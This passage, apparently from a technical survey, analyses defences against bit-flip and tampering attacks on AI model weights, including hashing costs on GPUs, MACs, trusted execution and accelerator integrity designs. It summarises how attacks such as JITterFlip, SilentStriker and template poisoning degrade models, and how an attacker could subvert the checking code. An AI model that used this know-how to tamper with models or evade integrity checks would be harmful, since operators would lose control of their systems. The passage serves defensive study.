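GPU memory is good enough for storing reference values if the concern is random faults, because a fault in a reference value causes a false alarm and the operator reloads a layer unnecessarily. A MAC key or the private key that signs the reference list should not be stored there, because an attacker who gains access to GPU memory could read it. Gan and Ghodsi's tool nevertheless copies its signing key into GPU memory.

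Moving the reference values to the host's main memory does not fully solve the problem. Copying all the weights to the host for each check is slow, so a defender would normally hash them on the GPU and send only the result. An attacker who can write to GPU memory can then change the hashing program. If they altered ten weights, the changed program only has to substitute the ten original values while it computes the hash. Mixing a fresh random number from the host into each hash would not prevent this. The host could copy a few randomly chosen blocks and hash them itself, but if only one of the 17 million blocks in a 70-gigabyte model were altered, the host would rarely choose it.

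Keeping the reference values on the host helps only while the attacker is confined to the GPU. The attack in *GPUBreach* started on the GPU and then took over the host.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor that even the operating system cannot read or alter. It can also sign a statement identifying the program it is running, a process called attestation. A TEE on the host processor protects the key and the comparison, but it normally receives data from the GPU through software that the attacker controls. That software could send the TEE an intact copy of the weights while the GPU computes with altered ones. The protected environment has to include the GPU to prevent this, as it does in the confidential-computing mode of NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell cards.

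An attacker who controls the host can also stop the check. Another machine should therefore request a result at regular intervals, each time with a new random number, and treat a missing result as a failure. The TEE signs the random number together with the result, so the attacker cannot replay an old one.

*Methods to protect neural network models* (2023), a US patent, describes an on-chip design. The model file contains a signed list of hashes, and the public key that verifies the list is in write-once memory, because an attacker who could replace the key could sign their own list. Before each layer runs, a cryptographic circuit copies the weights into the accelerator's on-chip memory in 2-megabyte segments and compares each segment's hash with the list. The accelerator then computes with the checked copy, so a later bit flip in main memory does not affect that layer.

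The patent's main example is a self-driving car. For a 70-gigabyte language model, the list would have about 33,000 hashes and take up a manageable space of roughly one megabyte. But ordinary GPUs have no such circuit, and their fast on-chip working memory keeps its contents only while a kernel runs, so the defender has to store anything needed between checks in the same DRAM as the weights.

### Scale factors, biases and normalisation weights

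A scheme that covers only the large weight matrices misses some of the most sensitive numbers in the model, including the scale factors. When Liu and Tsai multiplied the main scale factors of a 4-bit model by 1.01, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by about 1%. Multiplying them by 1.02 raised it from about 11 to more than a million, though such an abrupt jump may be peculiar to that model. Attackers can also manipulate scale factors to force outputs of their choice, as in an attack on image models cited in *JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

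If each block of 32 four-bit weights in a quantised model shares one 16-bit scale factor, hashing the scale factors as well as the weights means processing an eighth more data. The extra work is well worth it for the defender.

Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, are another easy target. Quantised image classifiers often store them as 32-bit integers, with a scale factor equal to the weight scale factor multiplied by the input scale factor. If these are 0.01 and 0.02, the bias's scale factor is 0.0002. Flipping the bit worth 2^30 then changes the bias by about 215,000, while flipping the sign bit of an int8 weight changes the weight by 1.28.

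*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) measured this difference in six classifiers. The expected squared change in the model's outputs was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a flip in a typical bias as for one in a typical int8 matrix. Quantised language models have a similar weak point in their normalisation weights, which rescale the intermediate results in each layer and usually keep a higher precision. An attack on these sensitive numbers reduced all ten models tested to guessing in 81.5% to 100% of runs, typically with 24 flips or fewer. These figures assume the attacker can place the faults ideally, but the attack can use a flip at almost any bit of these numbers, so it needs far less precise targeting than one that depends on particular bits.

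Leaving the normalisation weights out of the check saves almost nothing. A language model with 80 layers, each with two sets of 8,192 normalisation weights, has about 1.3 million of them, which take up 2.6 megabytes in a 16-bit format. At the bit-flip density that *GPUThor* reports for the A6000, that much memory would contain about 300 vulnerable bits.

The files distributed with the weights also need protection. The serving software inserts each request into a template before passing it to a language model, and the template can contain further instructions. Publishers often sign the weights but not the templates. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this gap, and finds that signing the whole release and verifying it at inference time prevents it. The operator can hash the loaded template along with the weights.

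### JITterFlip and the code around the model

Serving software often compiles parts of a model's computation while it runs (just-in-time, or JIT, compilation). For each request, code on the host processor chooses a compiled version and sends the work to the GPU. In *JITterFlip*, Wang and colleagues used Rowhammer to flip a single bit of this host code in the computer's main memory. The weights and the GPU kernels stayed intact, so no check of either could detect the flip.

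The attack was tested on four language models, two of which also accept images. One choice of bit made the models write gibberish. Another left the answers unchanged but made them 97 to 125 times slower, so a request that had taken about a second took 76 to 107 seconds. The attacker needed to know which version of the serving software the model ran on, but nothing about the model itself.

Wang and colleagues also tried two defences on a smaller model. One, LM-Fix, compares a layer's output with stored values. It detected and repaired all four weight flips they injected, but missed both code faults. Other checks of the output could detect the gibberish, but the operator would have to monitor response times to detect the slowdown.

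The full attack ran on only one desktop computer, with older DDR4 memory without ECC, and on one version of PyTorch. A server with ECC would be harder to attack. Most decision points in the code are also useless to an attacker. Of the 40 that Wang and colleagues ranked as most promising, 15 had a large effect on at least one model, and they found none by testing points at random. A software update could also move these points, so the attacker would have to search again.

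The operator can reduce this risk by hashing the host code and GPU kernels in memory as well as the weights. A publisher can supply hashes for ready-made libraries, but not for JIT-compiled code, which is generated on the operator's machine. Like quantised weights, that code needs reference values from the trusted conversion step, and the operator has to stop the software from recompiling it later.

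Wang and colleagues warn that the checking code can be a target too. A bit flip could make it raise an alarm when two values match instead of when they differ. The check would then accept altered weights, but the operator would soon notice false alarms for intact layers unless every layer had been altered. A flip that stopped the check from running would raise no alarm. To guard against both, the operator can occasionally include a deliberately altered test block and confirm that the check rejects it.

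### Activations and cached data

Activations, the intermediate results that pass from one layer to the next, differ for every request, so the defender cannot store reference values for them in advance. The serving software could compute a tag when it writes activations to memory and check the tag when it reads them back, but it would have to do this at every layer for every request. The patent's design does not protect activations.

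The key-value cache of a language model is easier to protect, because each part stays the same once the software has written it. Protecting it also matters more, because a server may reuse cached data for several users, so one bit flip could affect all of them. The software can hash each block when it is complete and check it before reuse, as Yamamoto and Matsuura did with SHA-256. But if an error occurs before the software computes the hash, the reference value will be based on the corrupted data, and later checks will not detect the error.

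## What does it cost to hash billions of parameters again?

To check the weights, a GPU has to fetch every byte of them from memory. A full pass over *M* bytes therefore takes at least *M*/*B* seconds, where *B* is the memory bandwidth. The hash needs arithmetic too. If the GPU can hash *H* bytes per second once the data has arrived, then

*T* ≥ max(*M*/*B*, *M*/*H*).

The total time is the longer of the fetch time and the compute time if the program fetches the next part of the weights while computing on the current one, and the sum of both if it does the two steps in turn.

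A model with 70 billion int8 weights takes up 70 gigabytes. Suppose it fits on one GPU that reads 8 terabytes per second, a round figure for a recent server card. Reading every weight once then takes 70/8,000 of a second, or about 9 milliseconds. A simple hash can run almost that fast. Cryptographic hashes usually take much longer, because the GPU can't do their arithmetic as fast as it reads the weights.

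### A full pass compared with inference

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it serves a single user, the GPU reads all 70 gigabytes of weights for each token, so it can produce at most about 114 tokens per second. Reading all the weights a second time to hash them before every token would double the memory traffic and halve the speed. Faster memory would shorten both reads equally, so hashing would still halve the speed.

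Operators usually process many requests together in a batch, though, and the GPU reads each weight once per step for the whole batch. It also reads the key-value cache of every request. With 100 requests and 0.7 gigabytes of cache each, a step reads 140 gigabytes of weights and cache and takes 17.5 milliseconds, so hashing all the weights at every step adds 50% to that time.

Long prompts change the ratio much more, because the GPU processes all of a prompt's tokens together and spends most of the time on arithmetic. Each token needs about two operations per weight. At an assumed 4 × 10^15 operations per second, a 10,000-token prompt takes at least 350 milliseconds, and a full pass adds 2.5% to that.

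A full pass over the weights before every token slows mixture-of-experts models much more than dense ones. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Suppose a model has one trillion int8 weights and uses 40 billion of them per token, with both split evenly over eight of the same GPUs. Each GPU holds 125 gigabytes of weights, and a full pass over them takes about 16 milliseconds. For a single user, it reads only 5 gigabytes per token, which takes 0.6 milliseconds. A full pass before every token would therefore make the model 26 times slower, compared with two times for the dense model.

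The defender could check only the experts that a token is about to use, which brings the factor back to about two. This saving shrinks as the batch grows. If each layer has 256 experts and each token picks eight at random, a batch of 64 tokens uses about 87% of the experts and a batch of 128 uses about 98%. On a busy server, checking a mixture-of-experts model therefore takes nearly as much work as checking a dense model of the same total size.

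*SilentStriker* notes that small machines sometimes keep most experts outside GPU memory and load them when needed. The GPU can hash each expert as it arrives. A PCIe 5.0 connection, the usual link between a GPU and its host, carries about 64 gigabytes per second, and current GPUs can compute SHA-256 faster than that.

### Many small messages or one large tensor?

NVIDIA has published speeds for cuPQC-Hash, its library of hash functions for GPUs. On an RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, the library processed between 388 and 891 gigabytes per second with SHA-2, SHA-3 and SHAKE, a relative of SHA-3 with adjustable output length. Hashing 70 gigabytes at those speeds would take between 79 and 180 milliseconds. If the card's memory delivers about 1.6 terabytes per second, even the fastest function used little more than half the bandwidth, so arithmetic was probably the bottleneck.

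These figures apply to large batches of separate 8-kilobyte messages. In a sample program from NVIDIA, each GPU thread hashes one complete message, and the speed comes from running thousands of threads at once. A weight matrix hashed as one long message would use only a single thread, because SHA-256 needs the result from each block before it can process the next. If that thread hashed 50 megabytes per second, an 875-megabyte layer would take 17.5 seconds.

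The remedy is to divide the weights into 8-kilobyte blocks, hash them separately, and combine the results in a Merkle tree. A 70-gigabyte model has about 8.5 million such blocks, enough to keep any GPU busy. Combining the hashes adds less than 2% to the computation, because SHA-256 calls its inner function 129 times for each 8-kilobyte block and only twice for each pair of hashes.

However, the root of this tree differs from the SHA-256 hash of the whole matrix. A defender who stored the ordinary hash of a file or layer cannot recompute it quickly on a GPU, so they need a new reference value computed with the same block size and tree.

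Hash trees also process data faster when they are larger. NVIDIA timed trees built with Poseidon2, a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs, in which each leaf held 128 numbers of 4 bytes. A tree with 65,536 leaves took 0.84 milliseconds, or 40 gigabytes per second, and one with 4.2 million leaves took 11.5 milliseconds, or 187 gigabytes per second. A defender who hashes many small matrices one after another will therefore get much less than the advertised speed. Poseidon2 is a poor choice for weights anyway, because it works on numbers below a 31-bit prime and ordinary 32-bit words would first need repacking.

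The documentation for NVIDIA's *cuPQC-Hash* describes two ways to build trees. In the first, each group of threads builds its own complete tree, so the GPU works on many trees at once. In the second, many groups build parts of one large tree and then join them. The first gives the highest throughput, while the second finishes a single tree sooner. The first looks more suitable for a full pass, with one or more trees per layer, because the defender cares about the total time. Both require the number of leaves to be a power of two. An 875-megabyte layer has about 107,000 blocks of 8 kilobytes, so its tree would need padding to 131,072 leaves, although the defender can hash the padding once and reuse the result.

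### Measurements on real models

Gan and Ghodsi measured hashing on complete models in GPU memory. Their tool, Sentry, verifies a model as it loads, but it could also hash the weights again later. It gives each GPU thread an 8-kilobyte block and combines the hashes in a tree. They compared Sentry with Python's standard hashing library, which reads the model as one stream on the CPU.

The largest model, GPT2-XL, had 1.6 billion parameters and occupied 8.6 gigabytes. Hashing it on the CPU took up to 26 seconds, a speed of about 0.3 gigabytes per second. On an RTX A6000, the GPU version was 269 times as fast with SHA-3. If the 26 seconds was for SHA-3, which seems likely because SHA-3 was the slowest hash, the GPU took about 0.1 seconds and processed 89 gigabytes per second. At that speed, a 70-gigabyte model would take 0.8 seconds.

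The factor of 269 is due as much to the slow baseline as to the GPU. The test machine had 64 CPU cores, but a single stream can use only one. Dividing the weights into blocks would let the cores hash in parallel and narrow the gap considerably. The speedup also depends on the hash function. With SHA-256, the GPU was only 11 times as fast as the CPU on the smaller GPT2 model, partly because modern CPUs have special instructions for that function. In NVIDIA's comparison, which used a 32-thread CPU, the factors ranged from 14 to 103.

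At 89 gigabytes per second, Sentry would have used 12% of the A6000's memory bandwidth of 768 gigabytes per second. Arithmetic probably accounts for much of the gap. The memory access pattern may also contribute, since GPUs read fastest when neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses, but Sentry's neighbouring threads read addresses 8 kilobytes apart.

Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of dealing with layers that are scattered across GPU memory.

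| Method | How it works | Extra memory for GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Coalesced | Copies all layers into one continuous stretch, then hashes it | 8,623 MB |
| Per-layer | Builds a separate tree for each layer | 54 MB |
| In-place | Looks up the address of each block and hashes all blocks together | 54 MB |

In-place hashing was the fastest in most tests. Coalescing was slightly slower, and it would be impractical on a server because it needs free memory equal to the size of the model. Hashing layer by layer was usually slowest, especially for ResNet152, which stores its weights in 932 separate pieces. For repeated checks, a sensible compromise would be to hash all blocks together and then combine the hashes by layer. The defender would still learn which layer to reload, but wouldn't have to start a small job for each layer.

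Sentry also offers a lattice hash, which adds up the block hashes instead of combining them in a tree. If the operator edits one block, the program can subtract its old hash and add the new one. Gan and Ghodsi measured it running up to 500 times as fast as a CPU version. But they used a sum of only 64 bytes, which is too short to be secure against someone who can alter many blocks, because known methods can find sets of changes whose hashes cancel. A tree is safer for weights, and faster updates matter little when the weights rarely change.

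None of these measurements were taken while a model was answering requests. A hash limited by arithmetic speed leaves most of the memory bandwidth free, while generating tokens for a single user is limited by memory bandwidth and leaves most of the arithmetic capacity free, so the two might run well at the same time. They would still compete for the GPU's threads and fast on-chip memory.

### How much arithmetic does each function need?

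The speed of a well-written program depends largely on how many basic operations the function performs per byte. The table gives rough counts of 32-bit operations, such as additions, XORs and rotations, based on the functions' definitions. The times assume that a GPU performs 20 trillion of these operations per second and reads 8 terabytes per second. Real programs will be slower because they never keep every unit of the GPU busy.

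| Function | Operations per byte | Minimum time for 70 GB | Limited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA3-256 | 55 | 190 ms | Arithmetic |
| SHA-256 | 34 | 120 ms | Arithmetic |
| BLAKE3 | 13 | 46 ms | Arithmetic |
| Polynomial MAC (Poly1305 type) | 3 | 11 ms | Both, about equally |
| xxHash3 | 1 | 9 ms | Memory |

This GPU can do only 2.5 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. SHA-256 needs about 14 times as many per byte, so faster memory would not speed it up. BLAKE3 needs fewer operations than SHA-256 mainly because it mixes each 64-byte block in seven rounds. The count for the polynomial MAC is based on the GPU multiplying as quickly as it adds, which is optimistic for the large products the MAC needs.

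Polynomial MACs look like the best value here. They take little longer than xxHash3 but, unlike it, have a proven bound on forgery. A GPU can also divide the work on one large tensor without changing the result. If *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the two halves of a layer with *q* chunks, then

*H*ᵣ(*W*) = *r*^(*q*/2) × *H*ᵣ(*W*₁) + *H*ᵣ(*W*₂) mod *p*.

In the toy layer, with *r* = 3 and *p* = 257, the bytes 5 and 253 hash to 33, and 12 and 7 hash to 129. Multiplying 33 by 3² and adding 129 gives 426, which is 169 modulo 257, the same hash as before. Thousands of threads can each process one stretch of the layer this way and combine their results at the end. The reference value doesn't depend on how the program divides the layer, so the same value works on any GPU.

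The drawback is that the GPU has to hold *r*, so an attacker who can read its memory may find the key. Against that attacker, a defender who wants to hash on the GPU is better off with BLAKE3 or SHA-256, which take 40 to 110 milliseconds longer per pass but don't depend on a secret. The hashing program remains exposed to attack in either case.

The ranking is different on CPUs. Amodo Design tested several functions on a 32-core AMD EPYC 9354P server processor. The fastest was SipHash-1-3, a keyed function designed for short inputs, which exceeded 50 gigabytes per second at every message size. BLAKE3 reached that speed only for messages above about 4 kilobytes, because its parallel design needs long inputs. GMAC was also fast, helped by the processor's built-in instructions for AES. GPUs generally lack such instructions, so a polynomial MAC based on ordinary multiplication, like Poly1305,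 suits them better than GMAC.

### Hashing the weights as the model uses them

The GPU already reads the weights to run the model, so a program could hash them during the same read. For a single user, a separate pass with a polynomial MAC would raise the time per token from about 9 to 19 milliseconds. Hashing each weight during the multiplication could reduce that to about 11 milliseconds, since the multiplication runs mostly on separate matrix units.

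Fusing the two saves far less time with SHA-256. It removes the 9-millisecond second read but leaves the 120 milliseconds of arithmetic, so each token would still take about 14 times as long as without a check.

A fused check could be built with NVIDIA's cuPQC functions. NVIDIA says programmers can call them from inside their own GPU kernels, so intermediate results stay in fast on-chip memory. But building a fused check is hard because matrix multiplication kernels read the weights in a way that suits multiplication.

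A kernel divides the matrix into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a group of threads. A tile of 128 by 64 int8 weights is 8,192 bytes, the same size as one of Sentry's blocks, but in a matrix stored row by row it is split into 128 separate pieces of 64 bytes. The defender would need a reference value for each tile, and would have to recompute them all if a software update changed the tile size. Serving software often uses different tile sizes for small and large batches, so the defender would need several sets of reference values.

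With large batches, the GPU also reads the same weights more than once. If a kernel handles 1,024 tokens in groups of 128, eight groups of threads load each tile. Hashing the tile at every load takes eight times as much work as hashing it once, but checking only the first load leaves the other seven unchecked. Some of those may fetch the tile from DRAM again after the cache has discarded it.

A separate pass can also miss a bit that has just flipped in DRAM if it checks a small layer right after the model has used it, because the GPU may supply the copy in its cache. This matters little for a pass over the whole model, which is far larger than the cache, but a program that checks single layers should wait until other data has displaced them from the cache.

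Timing is another problem, because a tile's hash is complete only after the kernel has read the whole tile, and by then the multiplication has probably started. The program must either delay the multiplication or be ready to discard its result. The defender would also have to replace the matrix library, since a vendor's ready-made kernels leave no place to insert a hash. For most operators, an occasional separate hashing pass is the better choice.

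### Copying the weights to the CPU

Hashing on the host removes the need to trust the hashing program on the GPU, but the weights must then cross the PCIe link. At 64 gigabytes per second, 70 gigabytes take 1.1 seconds to transfer, 125 times as long as reading them on the GPU. If the CPU can hash 50 gigabytes per second and hashes the data as they arrive, the whole pass takes about 1.4 seconds.

The model can keep running in the meantime, and inference should hardly slow down, because the copy uses less than 1% of the GPU's memory bandwidth. The load on the host is larger, and its processor also has to run the serving software. In Amodo Design's tests with real network traffic in 4,096-byte packets, GMAC needed 16 threads to keep up with a link of 50 gigabytes per second, and SipHash needed 32. BLAKE3 couldn't keep up at that packet size even with every available thread.

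Host memory can also become a bottleneck, because the data are written to it and then read by the processor. Amodo Design had this problem with a BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor and encryption hardware. The card hashed only about 20 gigabytes per second, less than half the speed of the link, because every packet crossed its memory twice. At that rate, hashing a 70-gigabyte model would take 3.5 seconds.

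The eight-GPU model takes longer to check. Each GPU has its own link, so all eight could deliver their 125-gigabyte shares at once in about two seconds, but a single processor hashing 50 gigabytes per second would need 20 seconds for the full terabyte. That is still practical for an occasional check, and it might be worthwhile for a defender who doesn't trust the code on the GPU.

Yamamoto and Matsuura also hash on the CPU, but they copy only single blocks of the key-value cache. A block of 5 megabytes would cross the link in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Checking weights this way would require copying much more data, because every request uses all or most of them.

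### Is scanning the weights "prohibitively expensive"?

*SilentStriker*, which makes this claim, does not measure the overhead. The paper focuses mainly on edge devices, such as phones and small computers, which have little computing power and often lack ECC. The models it attacks have 3 to 32 billion parameters.

The claim is wrong for an occasional scan, even on such devices. Any device that runs a dense model for one user already reads all the weights for every token, so reading them once more takes about as long as generating one extra token. Suppose a small computer reads 100 gigabytes per second and runs a model with 8 billion int8 weights. It needs 80 milliseconds per token, and a full pass with a fast hash takes about the same time. One pass per minute would use 0.13% of its time. Even SHA-256 on one processor core, at an assumed 1 gigabyte per second, would finish in eight seconds.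 On many small devices, the processor and the GPU share one memory, so the processor could hash the weights without copying them first.

*SilentStriker* makes a stronger case about gradient checks than about hash comparisons. Unlike hashing, gradient checks require a forward and a backward pass through the model, and the backward pass needs much more memory than inference does.

The claim also holds when checks are very frequent. The table shows how much a full hashing pass adds to different pieces of work on the 70-gigabyte model, first at memory bandwidth and then at 388 gigabytes per second, the lowest speed NVIDIA reports for its cryptographic hashes.

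| One full pass for every ... | Time without the check | Added by a 9 ms pass | Added by a 180 ms pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token, single user | 9 ms | 100% | About 2,100% |
| Step, batch of 100 | 17.5 ms | 50% | About 1,000% |
| Prompt of 10,000 tokens | 350 ms | 2.5% | 51% |
| Answer of 500 tokens, single user | 4.4 s | 0.2% | 4% |
| Minute of operation | 60 s | 0.015% | 0.3% |

Computing a cryptographic hash before every token is clearly too slow. Hashing once per answer is practical with a single user. On a busy server, one pass checks the weights for all the requests in a batch, so the defender has no reason to hash separately for each answer. Separate passes would also take too long. With batches of 100 requests and answers of 500 tokens, the GPU finishes about 11 answers per second, and a 180-millisecond pass for each would require two seconds of hashing per second.

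Not scanning the weights can have serious consequences. *SilentStriker* reports that flipping 50 bits in an 8-billion-parameter model reduced its score on school mathematics problems from 65.7% to 7.6%. A cryptographic hash of the weights would reveal such a change at the next scan.

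## Can hardware check every weight as it is read?

A GPU can use altered weights many times between two software checks. A circuit between the memory and the arithmetic units could instead check each block of weights every time the chip reads it. Some Intel processors have done this kind of checking since 2015, though only for a small part of their memory. The main obstacle on an accelerator is memory traffic, because the chip has to fetch the check values along with the weights.

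### A tag for every block of memory

The chip divides its external memory into blocks, usually of 64 bytes. Each time it writes a block, it computes a tag with a MAC,

*T* = MAC(*K*, data || address || version),

and writes the tag to external memory too. The key *K* never leaves the chip. When the chip reads the block back, it computes the tag again and stops if the two differ. A guess at a 56-bit tag succeeds about once in 7 × 10^16 attempts.

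The address ties the tag to its place, like the layer and block numbers in a software MAC. The version number, which goes up at every write, stops replay attacks. Suppose the operator fine-tunes the toy layer, and its third weight changes from 12 to 9. An attacker who recorded the old block and its tag can write both back. The old weights would pass if the tag covered only the data and address, since the chip made that tag for that address. But the chip now includes version 2 when it computes the tag, so the result doesn't match the old tag, which was made with version 1.

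The version numbers are difficult to store securely. A 70-gigabyte model has 1.1 billion blocks of 64 bytes, far too many for the chip to store a number for each. If the numbers are in external memory, the attacker can restore the old number together with the old block and tag.

A counter tree closes this gap. In Intel's SGX, a system that isolates sensitive programs from the rest of the computer, the version numbers are 56-bit counters. Each 64-byte node holds eight counters and a 56-bit tag, which together use 504 of its 512 bits. Each node's tag depends on a counter in its parent node, and so on up to a root that stays inside the chip.

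1. To write a block, the chip adds one to the block's counter and to one counter at each level above it, then recomputes the tags on that path.
2. To read a block, it checks the block's tag using the block's counter, then checks the node that holds this counter using the parent's counter.
3. It continues upwards until it reaches the root or a node that it has already checked and still has in its cache.

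An attacker can restore everything in external memory to an earlier state, but the old nodes no longer match the root.

| What the attacker writes to memory | Tag over data | Data and address | Data, address and stored version | The same with a counter tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A block with flipped bits | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| A block and tag from another address | Missed | Detected | Detected | Detected |
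| An old block and tag | Missed | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| An old block, tag and version number | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected |

This protection takes up a lot of memory. In *GuardNN*, Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) put the overhead of SGX's version numbers at 11%, since each 64-byte block needs a 56-bit (7-byte) number. A 56-bit tag for each block adds another 11%. Including its upper levels and their tags, the tree is one seventh the size of the data. A 70-gigabyte model would need about 10 gigabytes for the tree, which would have about ten levels, and 7.7 gigabytes for the data blocks' tags.

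These tags detect changes that bypass the memory controller, such as Rowhammer flips or tampering with the memory chips. Like ECC, they miss whatever a malicious program writes through the controller, because the chip computes a valid tag for the new data. Even so, tags over the whole memory, including the page tables, would have hindered *GPUBreach*.

### Why weights don't need a counter tree

A replay attack needs an old block and tag that were once valid for the same address under the same key. The chip writes each weight once, when it loads the model, and only reads it during inference. If the chip chooses a new key for each session, each address has had only one valid tag under that key, so the attacker has no older block and tag to restore. The version number can therefore be a constant for all the weights.

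GuardNN, an accelerator design by Hua and colleagues, uses this idea. The chip keeps one counter for the weights and increases it only when the user loads new ones. Activations change with every request, but the accelerator writes them in a known order, so they need only two more counters. One counts the inputs so far, and the other counts the layers written for the current input. The input counter has 53 bits and would take about 280,000 years to overflow at 1,000 inputs per second. The chip keeps no version numbers in external memory, so it needs no tree to protect them.

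GuardNN also needs only an eighth as many tags as SGX, because the accelerator in the study moves data in 512-byte pieces and one tag per piece is enough. In simulations of four image classifiers, Hua and colleagues found that encryption and tag checking together slowed them by less than 2%, compared with about 29% for an SGX-style scheme. Memory traffic rose by 0.8%, compared with 29% for the SGX-style scheme.

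GuardNN also has an FPGA prototype with a slowdown of 0.27 to 1.83%, but the prototype only encrypts the weights and does not check tags. This encryption alone would not stop a bit flip, because it XORs the data with a secret pad. A flipped bit in the encrypted weight therefore flips the same bit in the decrypted one.

The simulated slowdowns also depend heavily on memory bandwidth. With four memory channels instead of one, the slowdown from the SGX-style scheme fell from 24–44% to 1–4%, because arithmetic had become the bottleneck. A language model serving one user is instead limited by memory bandwidth, so every extra percent of memory traffic adds about a percent to the time per token.

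Per-block tags cannot detect changes made before the chip loaded the model. GuardNN therefore hashes the weights as they arrive and the instructions it receives from the host. It signs these hashes together with those of the input and output, and the user can compare them with the expected values. An attacker who controls the host can still make GuardNN compute the wrong thing, but the user would notice.

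*TNPU* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a related design for the small neural processors built into phone chips. It keeps the version numbers in software. Each tensor (an array of weights or activations) has one version number, which the program driving the neural processor includes with every command to read or write that tensor. The list of version numbers takes up 1.3 kilobytes on average and is stored in a region of memory that a conventional counter tree protects.

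In simulations of 14 models on two processors, TNPU slowed inference by 9.0% and 8.6%, compared with 21.1% and 17.3% for a counter tree over all of memory. The tree was slowest for models that look up scattered rows of a large table, because the chip's cache rarely held the counters it needed. Most of TNPU's remaining slowdown comes from its tags. Each 64 bytes of data has an 8-byte tag, which adds 12.5% to the data read, and the measured increase in traffic was 12.3%. The tags probably explain much of the difference from GuardNN's 2%, since both designs avoid the tree.

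The table below estimates the effect of block size for a 70-gigabyte model on the GPU from the earlier examples, which reads 8 terabytes per second. The estimates assume 56-bit tags, a single user, and checking circuits that keep up with the memory.

| Arrangement | Extra memory | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | None | 8.8 ms |
| 64-byte blocks with a counter tree | 17.7 GB | 11.0 ms |
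| 64-byte blocks, constant version | 7.7 GB | 9.7 ms |
| 512-byte blocks, constant version | 1.0 GB | 8.9 ms |
| One tag for each of 80 layers | 560 bytes | 8.8 ms |

Even the most expensive arrangement adds only 25% to the time per token, while a separate software pass before every token would double it.

### One tag for a whole layer

*SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the stored tags to one per layer. The chip still computes a tag for each block as the data arrive, but it XORs all the block tags of a layer together and compares only the result with the layer's stored tag.

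XOR gives the same result in any order, so if the tags covered only the data, an attacker could swap two blocks within a layer without changing the layer's tag. SeDA prevents this by including the layer number and the block's position, address and version in each block's tag. The tags also need a secret key, because with unkeyed hashes an attacker could find altered blocks whose hashes cancel, much as with a CRC.

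Xuan and colleagues simulated 13 models on a server accelerator based on Google's first TPU and on a phone processor. The table compares their results with those of the two earlier designs. The last column gives the slowdown from an SGX-style tree in each study.

| Design | Data per stored tag | Source of the version number | Slowdown | Slowdown with a tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardNN | 512 bytes | Counters on the chip | Under 2% | 29% |
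| TNPU | 64 bytes | Software on the host processor | 9% | 17 to 21% |
| SeDA | One layer | The known order of access | Under 1% | 21 to 22% |

These slowdowns come from simulation, and the simulated memory was slow by current standards. The server accelerator in the SeDA study read 20 gigabytes per second, 400 times less than the GPU in the previous table. The exact percentages may differ on faster hardware, but the ranking should hold because it depends on how much extra data each design reads.

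A tag for a whole layer also delays the result of the check, so the chip must be able to discard the layer's output. SeDA can also use a single tag for the whole model, but then the chip detects a change only after inference has finished. That may be acceptable for a language model if the server holds back each token until the check is complete.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert would need its own tag, because the chip might read only some of the experts in a layer. The chip must also include each block in the check exactly once. If it reads a block twice and includes both tags, the tags cancel and the block goes unchecked.

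SeDA also encrypts the weights, but the encryption looks unsafe. To save hardware, it encrypts the 16-byte pieces of a block with one shared pad, XORed with successive round keys, which AES derives from its main key. An attacker who knows two neighbouring pieces, perhaps because the model is public, can XOR them with their encrypted forms to cancel the pad and get the XOR of two successive round keys. In AES-128, that is enough to compute the main key. The weights would then no longer be secret, but the integrity check would still work because the tags use a separate key.

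### Fitting the blocks to the way the chip reads

A tag over a large block works well only if the chip needs the whole block at once. If a tile of the matrix covers only part of a block, the chip must fetch the rest just to check the tag.

In *S2Loop*, Strzeszynski, Tong and colleagues give the example of a layer that writes a 12 × 12 array in 4 × 4 tiles, which the next layer reads in 6 × 6 tiles. With one tag per 2 × 4 block, the second layer reads 24 tags and 48 numbers it doesn't need. With 2 × 2 blocks, it reads 36 tags and no unneeded numbers. If a tag is as large as one number, the smaller blocks halve the extra traffic, from the equivalent of 72 numbers to 36.

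The SquareLoop program searches for the best block shapes and reading order for a given model and chip. Compared with a protected chip that computes new tags between every two layers, it made inference 1.03 to 1.08 times as fast for ResNet-18 and 1.69 to 1.82 times as fast for MobileNetV3. These figures don't measure the remaining slowdown relative to an unprotected chip.

Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, calculate the block size directly. In each dimension, the block length is the greatest common divisor of the lengths of the tiles' overlapping and non-overlapping parts. For tiles of length 4 and 6 that overlap by 2, these lengths are 2, 2 and 4, so the block length is 2. The paper extends SeDA and comes largely from the same researchers. It repeats SeDA's slowdown figures, so it does not confirm them independently.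 It also estimates that the energy used for memory access rises by less than 1.6%, compared with about 30% for an SGX-style tree.

Most of this work on shapes matters for activations, which one layer writes and another reads. The operator can arrange weights in advance to suit the program that will read them. The method still helps with weights if that program uses different tiles for small and large batches. For example, 64 × 64 blocks fit int8 tiles of both 128 × 64 and 64 × 128, and each tag covers 4 kilobytes.

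The checking circuits must also keep up with the memory. Strzeszynski and colleagues found that protection made one MobileNetV3 layer 12 times slower with two AES engines but caused almost no slowdown with 32. The block shape had to change with the number of engines. With large blocks designed for a single engine, the layer remained about three times slower however many engines they added, because each block occupies one engine while the rest are idle.

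A current server GPU would need many more. The 2026 co-design paper lists an AES engine that has 78,800 logic gates and encrypts 16 bytes per clock cycle. Checking weights at 8 terabytes per second would take about 330 of these engines, assuming they run at 1.5 gigahertz. Together they would have 26 million gates, a small number for a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Power is a greater concern, because at the listed 165 picojoules per 16 bytes the engines would draw about 83 watts, though a newer manufacturing process would reduce this. A chip that only had to authenticate public weights could leave out most of the encryption and use a polynomial MAC.

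### A chip that hides parity under encryption

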